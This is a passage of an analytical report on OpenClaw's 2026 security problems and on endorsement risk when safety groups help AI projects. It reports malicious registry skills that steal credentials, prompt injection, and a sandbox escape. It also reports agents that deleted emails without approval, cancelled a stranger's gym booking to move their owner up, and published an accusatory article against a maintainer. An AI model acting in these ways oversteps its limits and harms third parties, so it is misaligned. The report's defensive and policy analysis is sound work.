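| Open Secure AI Alliance | Not stated on its home page | Members, after public comment | None yet |

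The tools with the best evidence of use solved a problem somebody already had. Bluesky's analysts were waiting for engineers, and Kyodo needed child-safety checks it couldn't afford to build. It is harder to persuade developers to use a fairness toolkit because it often starts by showing them that their model is biased, which gives them another problem to fix, perhaps close to a deadline.

They also fitted into work people were already doing. Osprey receives Bluesky's existing event stream and passes its decisions to the moderation console Bluesky already had. The Apache scans followed each project's own account of its risks and delivered the results through the usual channel for security reports. Fitting into existing work takes effort from the supplier, as ROOST found when it rebuilt Cove.

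Funding for maintenance probably helps too, since company-backed fairness tools have a steadier record, but sponsors can lose interest. The Apache initiative has promised to run for at least three years, but more than half of the fairness projects had become inactive by that age. Free software can also cost its users money. Kyodo, for example, still pays to run Coop.

Shared control partly protects a tool against losing its sponsor. If Discord stopped working on Osprey, engineers at Bluesky and elsewhere would have the right and a good reason to carry on. A tool with one maintainer has no such backup. But the case for shared control is weaker than the case for usefulness, because useful tools tend to attract contributors anyway.

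Osprey and Coop have been open-source projects for less than two years, so it is too early to tell from them what makes a tool last. ROOST also has little reason to write about platforms that tried its tools and stopped using them. Interviews with those platforms would help to separate the conditions that keep a tool in use from those that successful projects merely happen to share.

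## OpenClaw and outside help with security in 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that became very popular in early 2026 and ran into serious security problems within weeks. NVIDIA, GitHub, OpenAI, Tencent and others then helped secure it. Its maintainers accepted a lot of this help, and some of it now protects every user automatically. But they left some of the strongest protections off by default, and most of the work protects an agent's owner rather than the people the agent deals with.

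### From weekend project to OpenAI

Peter Steinberger, a developer in Vienna, began OpenClaw in November 2025 as a way to relay WhatsApp messages. The project had several other names, including Clawdbot and Moltbot, before it became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as an autonomous agent that runs on the user's own computer. The user sends it a request through an ordinary messaging app. A language model such as Claude decides what to do, and OpenClaw does it using whatever files, accounts and passwords the user has given it.

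According to Willison (2026), OpenClaw had 196,000 stars on GitHub and 10,000 commits from 600 contributors by mid-February. By late August it had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks. In *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, GitHub called OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the site's history.

Accidents started early. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that after Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave his agent access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. Another user, Summer Yue, told her agent to suggest which emails to delete and then wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and the condensed version left out her instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and she had to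 run to her computer to stop it.

In mid-February, Steinberger announced on his site, steipete.me, that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation.

### Malicious skills and exposed machines

People extend OpenClaw with skills, which are instructions, sometimes with code attached, that tell an agent how to do a task. Anyone can share a skill on ClawHub, the project's public registry. Most skills are largely plain English, but the agent follows them with all the access its owner has granted. An instruction to send the owner's passwords to a stranger can therefore do as much damage as a malicious program.

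The security company Koi began auditing ClawHub in late January. It found that 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious, and later raised the number to 824 as the registry grew (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026, *ClawHub Security Signals*). A second security team attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that these skills stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys people use to pay for AI models. Attackers gave them names resembling those of popular skills and inflated their download counts. They needed only a text file and an account more than a week old to publish one.

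Attackers could also target OpenClaw without using ClawHub. SecureMac's *The Clawdbot / Moltbot / OpenClaw Fiasco* (2026) mentions malware that copied secrets from OpenClaw's configuration. *ASTELD* (2026), which draws on other groups' reports, says that more than 500,000 copies of OpenClaw were reachable from the internet, and that attackers could use known flaws to run commands on more than 15,000 of them. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that someone stole the publishing login for Axios, a JavaScript library, and released a malicious version that reached computers running OpenClaw.

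### More reports than maintainers could read

Security researchers responded with 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, or about 12 a day, according to Steinberger's post for OpenClaw, *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*. The maintainers published 535 of them as real weaknesses and closed 746 as invalid. Reports marked critical were less reliable than the rest, and 95 of the 109 were invalid by the project's standards. Some reports complained that an agent could run commands, which is one of its intended functions.

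The maintainers wrote SECURITY.md, which sets out whom OpenClaw trusts and what behaviour they expect, to help them close bad reports quickly. The Apache Software Foundation's threat models serve a similar purpose. The share of OpenClaw reports that count as invalid therefore depends on the project's own rules. For example, OpenClaw assumes "one trusted person per agent", so if two colleagues share an agent and one uses it to read the other's files, the maintainers regard that as the intended design.

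Ordinary contributions were an even bigger burden. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 16,859 pull requests in March, more than 500 a day. Steinberger calls them "prompt requests" because so many come from people who asked an AI agent to write them. Some contributors opened hundreds at once. Others copied other contributors' pull requests to collect merges, because OpenClaw displayed badges for merged work and maintainers had treated the badges as a sign of trust.

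The maintainers stayed open to newcomers, but they began to look for screenshots, test results and transcripts of the contributor's conversation with the agent. They often rewrote a promising change themselves. They also use AI tools to sort and review the queue, but it has kept growing. Kip's *The Clawtributor* (2026) describes one agent's first accepted fix, which was number 149,108 in September. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests together, and Xiong and Zhang's collection from the summer stopped at 96,000, so people and agents were probably still adding about 20,000 items a month.

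Security work could help a newcomer stand out. Vincent Koc, now the project's chief architect, told GitHub that Steinberger ignored him at first and that he took up security work to get Steinberger's attention.

### The help that arrived

The most useful help may have come from people who stayed with the project. Tencent supplied full-time maintainers for security and ClawHub, and a direct line to its security team. Red Hat has a team working on OpenClaw that includes a core maintainer. NVIDIA contributed engineers early on and built NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw inside a restricted environment called OpenShell. Steinberger thanks NVIDIA warmly, but he also tested NemoClaw and broke out of its sandbox in half an hour, according to *OpenClaw Foundation*, someone's notes on a talk he gave in April.

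Automated tools took over some of the checking. CodeQL, Semgrep and OpenAI's Codex Security now look for weaknesses in code before maintainers merge it. VirusTotal scans skills on ClawHub with about seventy antivirus programs, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector scans them for risky instructions.

GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund offered training and contact with other maintainers. Josh Lehman, who maintains OpenClaw, said he had learned what to ask his AI agents to do about security. Josh Avant remembered a presenter whose first advice was to get a cup of coffee and take a breath. These comments suggest that exhausted maintainers valued the company of people with the same problem, but they appeared in GitHub's own article about the project and don't show how much the training changed the code.

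Steinberger complained mainly about people who reported problems and left him to fix them. He wants researchers to get more credit for fixing a weakness than for giving it a frightening title. He was particularly annoyed by a February paper, *Agents of Chaos*, in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He says the researchers had disabled the guardrails and presented the result as normal behaviour, though the paper later acknowledged the change.

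### What users get by default

Steinberger's account from the spring, together with the foundation's later description of NemoClaw, shows which protections reached everyone:

| Protection | Who gets it |
|---|---|
| Automated scans and tests of new code | Everyone who updates |
| A smaller core program with fewer dependencies | Everyone who updates |
| Stricter lists of what an agent may do | Everyone who updates |
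| Scans of skills on ClawHub | Everyone who installs skills from there |
| Sandboxing, which limits what the agent can reach | Users who turn it on |
| A check on each action through OpenAI's Codex | Users who connect Codex |
| NVIDIA's OpenShell environment | Users who install NemoClaw |

Most of the automatic protections are as unobtrusive as safetensors, but sandboxing gets in the way because people install OpenClaw so that it can reach their files and accounts. When the maintainers tightened restrictions on an agent's workspace, users complained. Steinberger told GitHub it was "a hard game" to find a default that was both convenient and safe enough.

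A stricter default was possible. NanoClaw, a much smaller rival with about 4,000 lines of core code, runs everything in containers (isolated compartments) by default. But people who choose NanoClaw may want isolation more than most OpenClaw users do, so OpenClaw's users might not have kept the same setting.

The companies that helped also had different needs from hobbyists. Steinberger says most of the hardening addressed threats that arise when several people share a system, which most users never face. He did it because businesses were running OpenClaw, and he admits that ordinary users lost some features as a result.

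Other critics think no default could solve the central problem, which is that an agent can mistake text in an email or on a web page for an instruction from its owner. Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. Aikido's *Why trying to secure OpenClaw is ridiculous* argues that prompt injection is unfixable as long as agents have to read untrusted material to be useful. Aikido is a security company, so it has some interest in alarming people. A sandbox can still limit the damage, but an agent that answers its owner's email has to be able to read messages from strangers and send replies.

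### Before and after

Steinberger says the number of incoming reports fell significantly as the code improved. Published advisories, which outsiders can count, partly support him. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found 150 between 17 and 28 February, or about 12 a day, and 247 from the start of March to 15 April, or about 5 a day. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 up to 15 May, which implies 132 more in the month after 15 April, or about 4 a day. Most of the drop came within weeks of the February peak. Public interest in OpenClaw was also falling after March, so fewer people may have been looking for weaknesses.

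Koi found that about 12% of the skills it audited were malicious, while ClawHub's own system gave that label to only 206 of 67,453 skills (0.3%) at the end of May. Comparing these figures overstates the improvement, because Koi and ClawHub used different methods and the registry had grown enormously. ClawHub's system also labelled another 25,504 skills (nearly 38%) "suspicious". Users may ignore warnings this common, as with Hugging Face's warnings about pickle files.

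Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared the three scanners that feed into these verdicts. They found that 82% of flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner, and they think this is because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills, mostly because of the code that came with them, whereas SkillSpector, which reads the instructions, flagged only 14. The researchers conclude that a registry needs several kinds of check.

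Xiong and Zhang, at Monash University, tested the scanners against human judgement. Two annotators read 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and decided which ones deserved a closer look. A scanner based on a language model caught 61% of those, VirusTotal caught 25%, and a scanner that searches for suspicious patterns caught 22%. Even among skills that no scanner had flagged, the annotators would have sent about a quarter for review. These rates may not hold for the whole registry, because the skills came from a pool of only 276 that matched an archive from March, and a skill that deserves review isn't necessarily malicious.

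User feedback can't make up for the scanners' weaknesses, because 78% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment. False alarms also take up the ClawHub team's time. In one month in the spring, the team closed about 460 appeals from authors who said the scanners had wrongly flagged their skills.

Running the same attacks on an early version and a recent one would directly measure how security has changed. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), a possible starting point, reports 205 attacks made in April on a variant called QClaw. Of these, 113 succeeded, including 86% of those aimed at credentials. Nobody seems to have repeated these attacks on a later version.

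### The foundation and late 2026

The OpenClaw Foundation opened in July as an American non-profit. *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation* names its first ten paid staff, six of them engineers. These hires address the shortage of reviewers. Steinberger used to make every release alone, but a second person now works on releases with him, and each one needs a sign-off.

The University of Michigan is the foundation's largest donor, and OpenAI is a major one. The foundation wants to be neutral ground for all AI companies, but it also says that Steinberger, who leads a team at OpenAI, "keeps making the calls", especially on technical matters. If he and OpenAI disagreed about a default setting, it isn't clear how much the foundation could do, though anyone could still fork the code.

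OpenClaw 2.0 came out at the end of August. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* that it brought stronger sandboxing, approval controls, records of what agents do, and different permissions for different people. These features mainly suit companies, which the project now hopes to attract. Red Hat became a sponsor in September, and the maintainers were still publishing new versions in October. None of the outside measurements above covers version 2.0.

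### Harm to people who don't use OpenClaw

In August, ABC News reported that an OpenClaw agent had cancelled another person's place on an Australian gym's waiting list. Andrew Bird, a software developer, had asked his agent to book a class, and it found a way to book further ahead than the gym's website allowed. Bird was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him up. It removed the person at the top, which moved him to third. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* recounts that when Bird asked the agent to undo this, it replied that it couldn't. The story depends largely on Bird's account, and he has since deleted his blog post about it.

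Aikido later tested whether an agent would behave this way. It built an imitation booking site with the same two flaws and ran ten conversations with an April version of OpenClaw and Claude Opus 4.6. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) reports that the agent broke the booking limit in nine conversations and cancelled a stranger's reservation in two. With only ten conversations, the true rate of cancellations could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Aikido left the model's extended reasoning off, which it thinks made refusals less likely.

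Most of the security work would have made no difference in Bird's case. Nobody attacked his agent or gave it a malicious skill. It used his login to do roughly what he had asked, and a sandbox that allowed it to book classes would also have allowed it to cancel them. Under the project's trust model, Bird was the one trusted person, and the model did not cover the stranger on the waiting list.

Approval controls are the main exception. If OpenClaw had required Bird to confirm each change to a booking, he would have had a chance to refuse. The requirement has to be part of the software because an agent can lose an instruction, as Yue's did after she told it to wait for approval. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-security agency, responded to the gym story by advising people to review and approve what their agents do, particularly when other users may be affected.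 But this protects strangers only if the owner reads the request and cares about the people it affects. Someone who badly wants a place in the class might approve the change anyway.

Open-source maintainers have been affected too. In February, an account that appeared to be an OpenClaw agent published an article accusing Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, of prejudice after he closed its pull request. Willison notes that some people doubted whether the agent had acted on its own, and its operator later contacted Shambaugh. Whether or not the agent acted alone, scanning OpenClaw's code for weaknesses wouldn't have prevented the article.

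The most reliable way to prevent the cancellation would have been for the gym's booking software to check that the person cancelling a reservation was the one who had made it. This is also a standard precaution against human intruders, but adding it was up to the software's developer, and none of OpenClaw's helpers were working with that developer.

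## When helping developers is read as endorsement

NVIDIA, OpenAI and OpenClaw's other sponsors lent the project their names as well as their engineers, and people who see those names may conclude more than the helpers intended. A safety group that works with open-source developers runs the same endorsement risk. Suppose it contributes a content filter to an AI project. People could draw four conclusions:

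- The group approves of the project.
- The group approves of releasing AI models openly.
- The filter shows that the product is safe.
- The project's developers approve of the group and whoever pays for it.

All four could be false even if the group was right to help. There have been public disputes about the last two. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had to tell people that it hadn't audited GPT-4, and Blender, a free program for making 3D images, gave up a sponsorship deal with Anthropic within a week. No AI safety group seems to have been in a public dispute about the first two, but there are some close parallels.

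### Why help looks like approval

People who treat help as a sign of approval may be reasoning correctly. In this invented example, an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a safety group approves of any given project. She also believes that the group helps 80% of the projects it approves of and 20% of the others. Out of 100 projects, it would approve of 30 and help 24 of them. It would also help 14 of the other 70. The group therefore approves of 24 of the 38 projects it helps, so when she sees it helping a project, she should raise her estimate to 63%. In symbols, with A for approval and H for help:

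P(A | H) = P(H | A) P(A) / [P(H | A) P(A) + P(H | not A) P(not A)] = 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 0.63

Suppose a group approves of 30 out of 100 projects but decides which to help by a published rule, such as helping any library with a million monthly downloads. If half of the approved projects and half of the other 70 qualify, the group helps 15 projects it approves of and 35 others. Approved projects are then 30% of those helped, the same as their share of all 100, so receiving help is not evidence of approval.

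This depends on her believing that the group follows its rule. If she thinks it is just as likely to be picking favourites, her estimate is 44%. A disclaimer has even less effect. If the group attaches the same one to all its help, whether or not it approves, she has no reason to change her estimate from 63% unless the disclaimer changes her mind about how the group chooses.

Picking favourites also affects how observers judge the projects that get no help. In the first version of the example, the group approves of only 6 of the 62 projects it doesn't help, so an observer who sees a project without help should lower her estimate of the chance that the group approves of it to about 10%.

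### Approval of the project

The closest parallel comes from outside AI. In October 2025 the laptop maker Framework began sponsoring Hyprland, which manages windows on Linux computers. It's FOSS's *Framework is Accused of Supporting the Far-right* explains that freedesktop.org, a home for shared Linux desktop software, had earlier banned Hyprland's lead developer over how the project moderated its chat. A thread on Framework's forum about whether the company was supporting far-right racists drew more than 1,300 replies. Framework's chief executive, Nirav Patel, answered that the company deliberately creates "a big tent" and doesn't choose partners by their beliefs or politics.

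Patel was in effect claiming that Framework's help didn't depend on approval. Critics had no rule to check, so they had to take his word for it. Framework had also publicly joked that same day in support of another Linux project, whose creator is known for right-leaning opinions, and to a suspicious reader this looked like a pattern.

An AI safety group would probably find the "big tent" answer harder to give. People expect a safety group to have a view on whether an AI project is dangerous, while few expect a laptop company to have a view on how a software project moderates its chat. If a safety group helps a project like OpenClaw while researchers are still finding serious weaknesses in it, people may reasonably assume that the group considered the danger and found it acceptable.

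### Approval of open release

Support for a safety tool can easily become an argument for openness, as happened with ROOST, an industry-funded maker of open safety tools. Khan (2025), in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, took funding from large technology companies as a sign that the benefits of an open approach to safety tools can outweigh the drawbacks. Mozilla's *ROOST* went further, presenting the launch as part of a larger effort for open-source AI. It noted that governments and laboratories had proposed limits on open-source AI in 2023 and declared that "the tide has shifted". Jernite, in *ROOST*, argued on Hugging Face's behalf that open development has advantages over development by single companies, and ROOST reprinted the piece on its site.

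Readers can therefore reasonably conclude that ROOST favors openness, but making a moderation console open is different from releasing a powerful model's weights. Google and OpenAI both fund ROOST's open tools while keeping their most capable models closed.

A group that opposes the open release of dangerous models can still want fewer malicious files on Hugging Face. No such group seems to have complained publicly that people mistook its tools for support of open release. A group worried about this could publish its position on open weights under its own name and limit the tool's documentation to the tool itself.

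### A certificate of safety

Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it gave early access to METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center. Some people came to believe that METR had audited GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR corrected them in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, calling the work informal pilots or research collaborations. The testers never had the final version of GPT-4 and couldn't retrain the versions they had. They had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right to publish what they found, and nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect the release. METR wanted to dispel the idea that it officially oversaw the laboratories and would raise the alarm if it saw something worrying.

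OpenAI had already described the limits on access in its system card, the long technical document that came with GPT-4. Evidently this didn't prevent the misunderstanding, perhaps because many more people heard that an outside group had tested the model than read the details.

Users can also mistake a clean result from an open-source safety tool for an endorsement. OpenClaw's skill scanners, for example, missed many skills that human readers thought deserved a closer look, and a user who sees a clean result can't know that.

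### Approval of the sponsor

In late April 2026 the Blender Foundation announced that Anthropic was joining its Development Fund as a Corporate Patron. The money would support core work, including the interface for extending Blender with Python code. Many of Blender's users are artists who strongly dislike generative AI. *Anthropic’s patronage of Blender downgraded to one-off donation* (Thacker, 2026) puts the contribution at €240,000 a year and reports reactions ranging from "this is a smart move" to "I will never donate to you again".

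Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. In *Anthropic AI funding Blender*, a thread on the Godot game engine's forum, one person argued that the company was buying favour, and probably influence, to offset a backlash among open-source developers. 80 Level's *Blender CEO On Anthropic Funding* covered a new connector between Claude and Blender, so Anthropic may simply have had a practical interest in a better Python interface.

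On 1 May, Siddi (2026), who leads Blender, apologised in *Upcoming Blender Development Fund and AI Policies* for not consulting contributors first. The foundation would keep the money as a single donation, and Anthropic supported the change. Siddi personally saw no difference between Anthropic and the fund's other large corporate members, but respected that many people did. Thacker reports Siddi's explanation that showing a member's logo or giving it a contact person could count as a relationship, whereas a donation required no agreement. Anthropic's logo then disappeared from the fund's website.

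Blender Foundation's *Funding Policy* states that a company's membership "does not imply alignment" with the company's mission, products or strategy. The April announcement linked to this policy, though the foundation may have changed the wording since. If the policy included that statement at the time, it did little to calm people.

Users of KDE, a Linux desktop project, had a similar argument when Framework became a patron. In *Framework becomes a KDE Patron*, one person complained that KDE's announcement was a big advertisement for the company, while another was happy to take the money and spend it on KDE's own principles.

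These disputes show that maintainers risk losing supporters over whose help they accept. Some of Blender's donors threatened to leave because of who else was donating. Maintainers would take the same risk by accepting a tool from a safety group funded by an AI laboratory, and some will sensibly refuse even if they like the tool.

### Free subscriptions and industry money

Laboratories also give their products to individual maintainers. In February 2026, Anthropic offered six months of its Claude Max plan. *Codex for Open Source* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded in March with six months of ChatGPT Pro and conditional access to its security tool. Both plans normally cost $200 a month.

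Some developers who discussed Anthropic's offer online called it a free trial for people who couldn't afford to continue, and too little in return for the open-source code used to train the models. Others answered that six months of an expensive tool was worth having and that nobody had to stay afterwards. The common fear of an unexpected bill at the end was mostly mistaken. According to Anthropic's *Thank you for everything you ship*, people who weren't already paying return to the free plan, and existing customers return to their old plan and rate unless they cancel.

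The first version of the offer required 5,000 GitHub stars or a million monthly downloads from one registry, and critics pointed out that some widely used scientific software fell well short. The current criteria don't mention stars. A maintainer can qualify with 200,000 monthly downloads across any registry, or with 500 other repositories that depend on her work. It isn't clear whether the complaints led to the change.

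The publicity conditions matter more for endorsement. Under Anthropic's *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions*, anyone who accepts a subscription lets the company publicly name them, their GitHub account and their projects. Taking part in further marketing is voluntary. Joining can also attract press coverage without Anthropic's involvement. When the company behind the database immudb got a place, FOSS Force (2026) quoted the company's chief technology officer, Dennis Zimmer, on the value of experienced engineers working with capable AI systems. A reader could easily take his praise for this way of working as praise for Anthropic.

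Industry-funded safety tools attract similar suspicion. When ROOST launched, critics objected that several of its backers had poor records on moderating their own services. One of Bluesky's advisers replied that no sizeable social site could manage moderation without a lot of AI, which is a fair defence of the tools but doesn't address the backers' records. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* was more favourable, because these companies were paying for safety work while others were retreating from it. Engadget's *Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google found new child safety group* reports that the partner companies supply technical expertise as well as money. That gives them some influence over the tools and is probably also one reason the tools work.

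### Safety groups that depend on the companies they test

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* is the harshest criticism of safety groups that cooperate with AI developers. Its author advises ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and objects to the work of METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. AI companies decide whether and when these evaluators get access, and on what terms of secrecy. Insiders told the author that they couldn't criticise the companies publicly without losing access. The paper also objects to evaluators listing AI companies as "partners", and argues that outsiders take the evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that nothing is urgent. It says all this gives the companies free public relations.

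Some commenters defended the evaluators, arguing that their work had helped AI laws pass and that lawmakers can more easily require a test that already exists. One commenter objected to the author's use of an evaluator's former housemate as evidence of bias. There is also some evidence that outside testing changes what developers do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. This is compatible with the author's claim that the public reads too much into a partnership.

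Outsiders have some reason to expect friendliness between safety groups and laboratories. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first organisations devoted to AI risk, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor.

METR has been unusually frank about the compromises in its relationships with AI companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could veto some of METR's earlier reports but not this one, though they could remove non-public information about themselves or leave the project without anyone announcing it. METR admits that it pushed back on relatively few of these removals. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly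 defensible nor particularly relevant, but it stands by its conclusions.

Groups that study open-weight models have less to lose by publishing a bad result, because they don't need permission to test the models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them made in partnership with a developer. The other three had no company involvement, and all covered models from DeepSeek or Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Groups testing open-weight models still need the maintainers' goodwill if they want them to accept a pull request.

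### Ethics-washing

Ethics-washing means using ethical statements or projects to gain a good reputation without changing conduct. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes it as ethics becoming "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint", where companies publish their values on their websites but base their real decisions on product plans and release dates.

Wanting a good reputation isn't enough to qualify. The deepfake project's leaders were partly trying to repair its reputation, but they also changed their conduct by enforcing their rules on ethical use.

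Restrictive licences lend themselves to ethics-washing because they are easy to adopt. Contractor and colleagues recommend them partly as a "strong signaling mechanism" that an owner takes ethics seriously. But a signal is strong only if careless people would find it hard to send, and an owner who doesn't intend to enforce a licence can still copy the file in a minute.

Model cards can mislead by what they leave out. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) counts concealing risks and known failures as a form of washing, along with making ethics pledges that have no policy, board or audits behind them. By that standard, a company that found a serious bias in its model and described only the training settings would be guilty. A hobbyist with an equally thin card may just have run out of time, and it would be unfair to accuse her of concealment. The two cards look the same,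 so a critic needs to find out what the developer knew.

Helpers can make this problem worse. When an outsider writes a detailed card, as in the model-card experiment, the developer looks careful even if she has tested nothing. Including the tester's name and the test date in every safety section would help.

Disclaimers take the least effort of all. Suppose a company labels a model "not for medical use" and then advertises it to clinics. The label protects only the company. If the company also blocked medical questions or turned clinics away, the label would describe what it actually does.

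### Published rules for choosing projects

A published rule is the only remedy that directly addresses the inference in the invented example, and it works only if the rule determines who gets help. Anthropic's thresholds are just minimum requirements, after which Anthropic chooses "in its sole discretion", with no appeal. There is a good reason for this, since people can buy stars and inflate download counts, but outsiders can't tell why one maintainer got a subscription and another didn't. OpenAI's offer was even vaguer because, as Willison noted, it gave no hint of exact metrics.

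A safety group could choose by lottery among the projects that meet its criteria, or publish a reason for each exception. It would also need criteria that don't depend on whether it approves of a project. If it helps only projects with a responsible-use policy, observers will rightly conclude that it approves of projects with such policies.

A neutral rule might commit the group to helping a project it considers harmful. The group could exclude a few kinds of project in advance, such as software for making sexual deepfakes. Helping a project would then show that it isn't one of the excluded kinds, which most groups could accept.

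### Limits on names and logos

Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* allows a company to state in plain text that its product runs Claude Code, but not to use the name or logo in a way that suggests Anthropic built, endorses or is a partner in the product. A safety group that publishes a scanner could adopt a similar rule, allowing developers to write "scanned with version 2 on 3 March" but not "approved by".

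The limits should apply to the helper as well. Anthropic's programme requires recipients to let it name them if they accept the gift. A safety group that didn't want to seem to be trading help for approval could ask each maintainer separately for permission to name them, and still help those who said no.

Removing a logo has drawbacks. Blender lost the prospect of regular income when it replaced a yearly membership with a single gift. People can also see from a logo who is funding a project, so a project that removes one has to disclose the money somewhere else, as Blender promises to do in its annual reports.

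### Disclosed money and independent control

Disclosure can take a single line. Tech Policy Press, which published Khan's article praising ROOST, added a note that the Knight Foundation funds both ROOST and the site. METR states that it takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but that it uses significant free access to their models. It also labels each evaluation to show whether the developer took part. Readers can then take the connection into account, though METR still depends on the companies for access.

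*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that risk assessments are more trustworthy when the assessors have no commercial or contractual ties to developers. It also discusses a proposed safe harbour that would give independent testers legal protection. More than 350 researchers and advocates supported the proposal in a 2024 open letter. Testers with that protection would have less need to stay on good terms with a company.

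A software project's independence depends mostly on who sets its priorities. Blender's policy gives donors no power over decisions, and the foundation tries to balance corporate and individual money so that no donor gains leverage. Donors can still have informal influence, since few people want to annoy their largest donor. ROOST would look more independent without its founders' seats on the technical committee, but it would lose people who have run moderation on very large platforms.

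### Stating what a tool doesn't test

METR's experience suggests that a tool should display its limits next to its results. A scanner could print "No malicious code found. This scan does not test the model's answers" after each scan. Users need that information anyway, and maintainers are unlikely to take offence because the message describes the scanner rather than their project.

### When help ends

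Helpers tend to keep their reasons for leaving vague. Anthropic, for example, can revoke a subscription if it decides that the recipient would expose it to reputational risk. This protects the company but increases endorsement risk, because if a helper can leave whenever it disapproves, people will take its staying as approval. A fixed term that ends for everyone, like the subscription's six months, is much weaker evidence that the helper approves of any one recipient. A group could combine a fixed term with a short list of reasons for leaving early, such as a project switching off the safety tool while still advertising it.

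The helper should also announce when it leaves a project. METR's pilot allowed companies to withdraw quietly, so a company with embarrassing results could in principle have been left out of the report. Leaving an open-source project has a limited effect in any case, because the licence lets the project keep the tool and the helper can withdraw only its people, money and name.

### The cost of speaking up

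A group may lose some of developers' trust whenever it publicly distances itself from their project. A maintainer who accepts an outside group's filter and then finds "we do not endorse this project" on the group's website may not accept the next one. OpenClaw's founder, for example, resented a published study of the project's weaknesses that he considered unfair. METR is restrained about making unflattering claims, which shows that even a group with independent funding feels this pressure.

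Staying silent about a project's problems also does harm, mostly to people outside the group helping it. If users think a tool certifies a product, they may take risks they would otherwise avoid. A group that never criticises the projects it helps will also struggle to convince anyone that its help doesn't mean approval.

Nobody seems to have measured how much a disclaimer reduces trust or how many misunderstandings it prevents. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could randomly assign users different versions of a notice, then ask them what the tool had tested and whether the tool's authors approved of the project. They could then ask maintainers which versions they would accept in a pull request.

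Until someone does this, it seems sensible to treat statements about a tool differently from criticism of a project. The group should always publish the limits of what a tool tests. It could handle criticism as many security researchers do, by telling the maintainers privately and publishing after a fixed period. If the group announces that period in advance and applies it to every project, maintainers will at least know what they are agreeing to when they accept its help.
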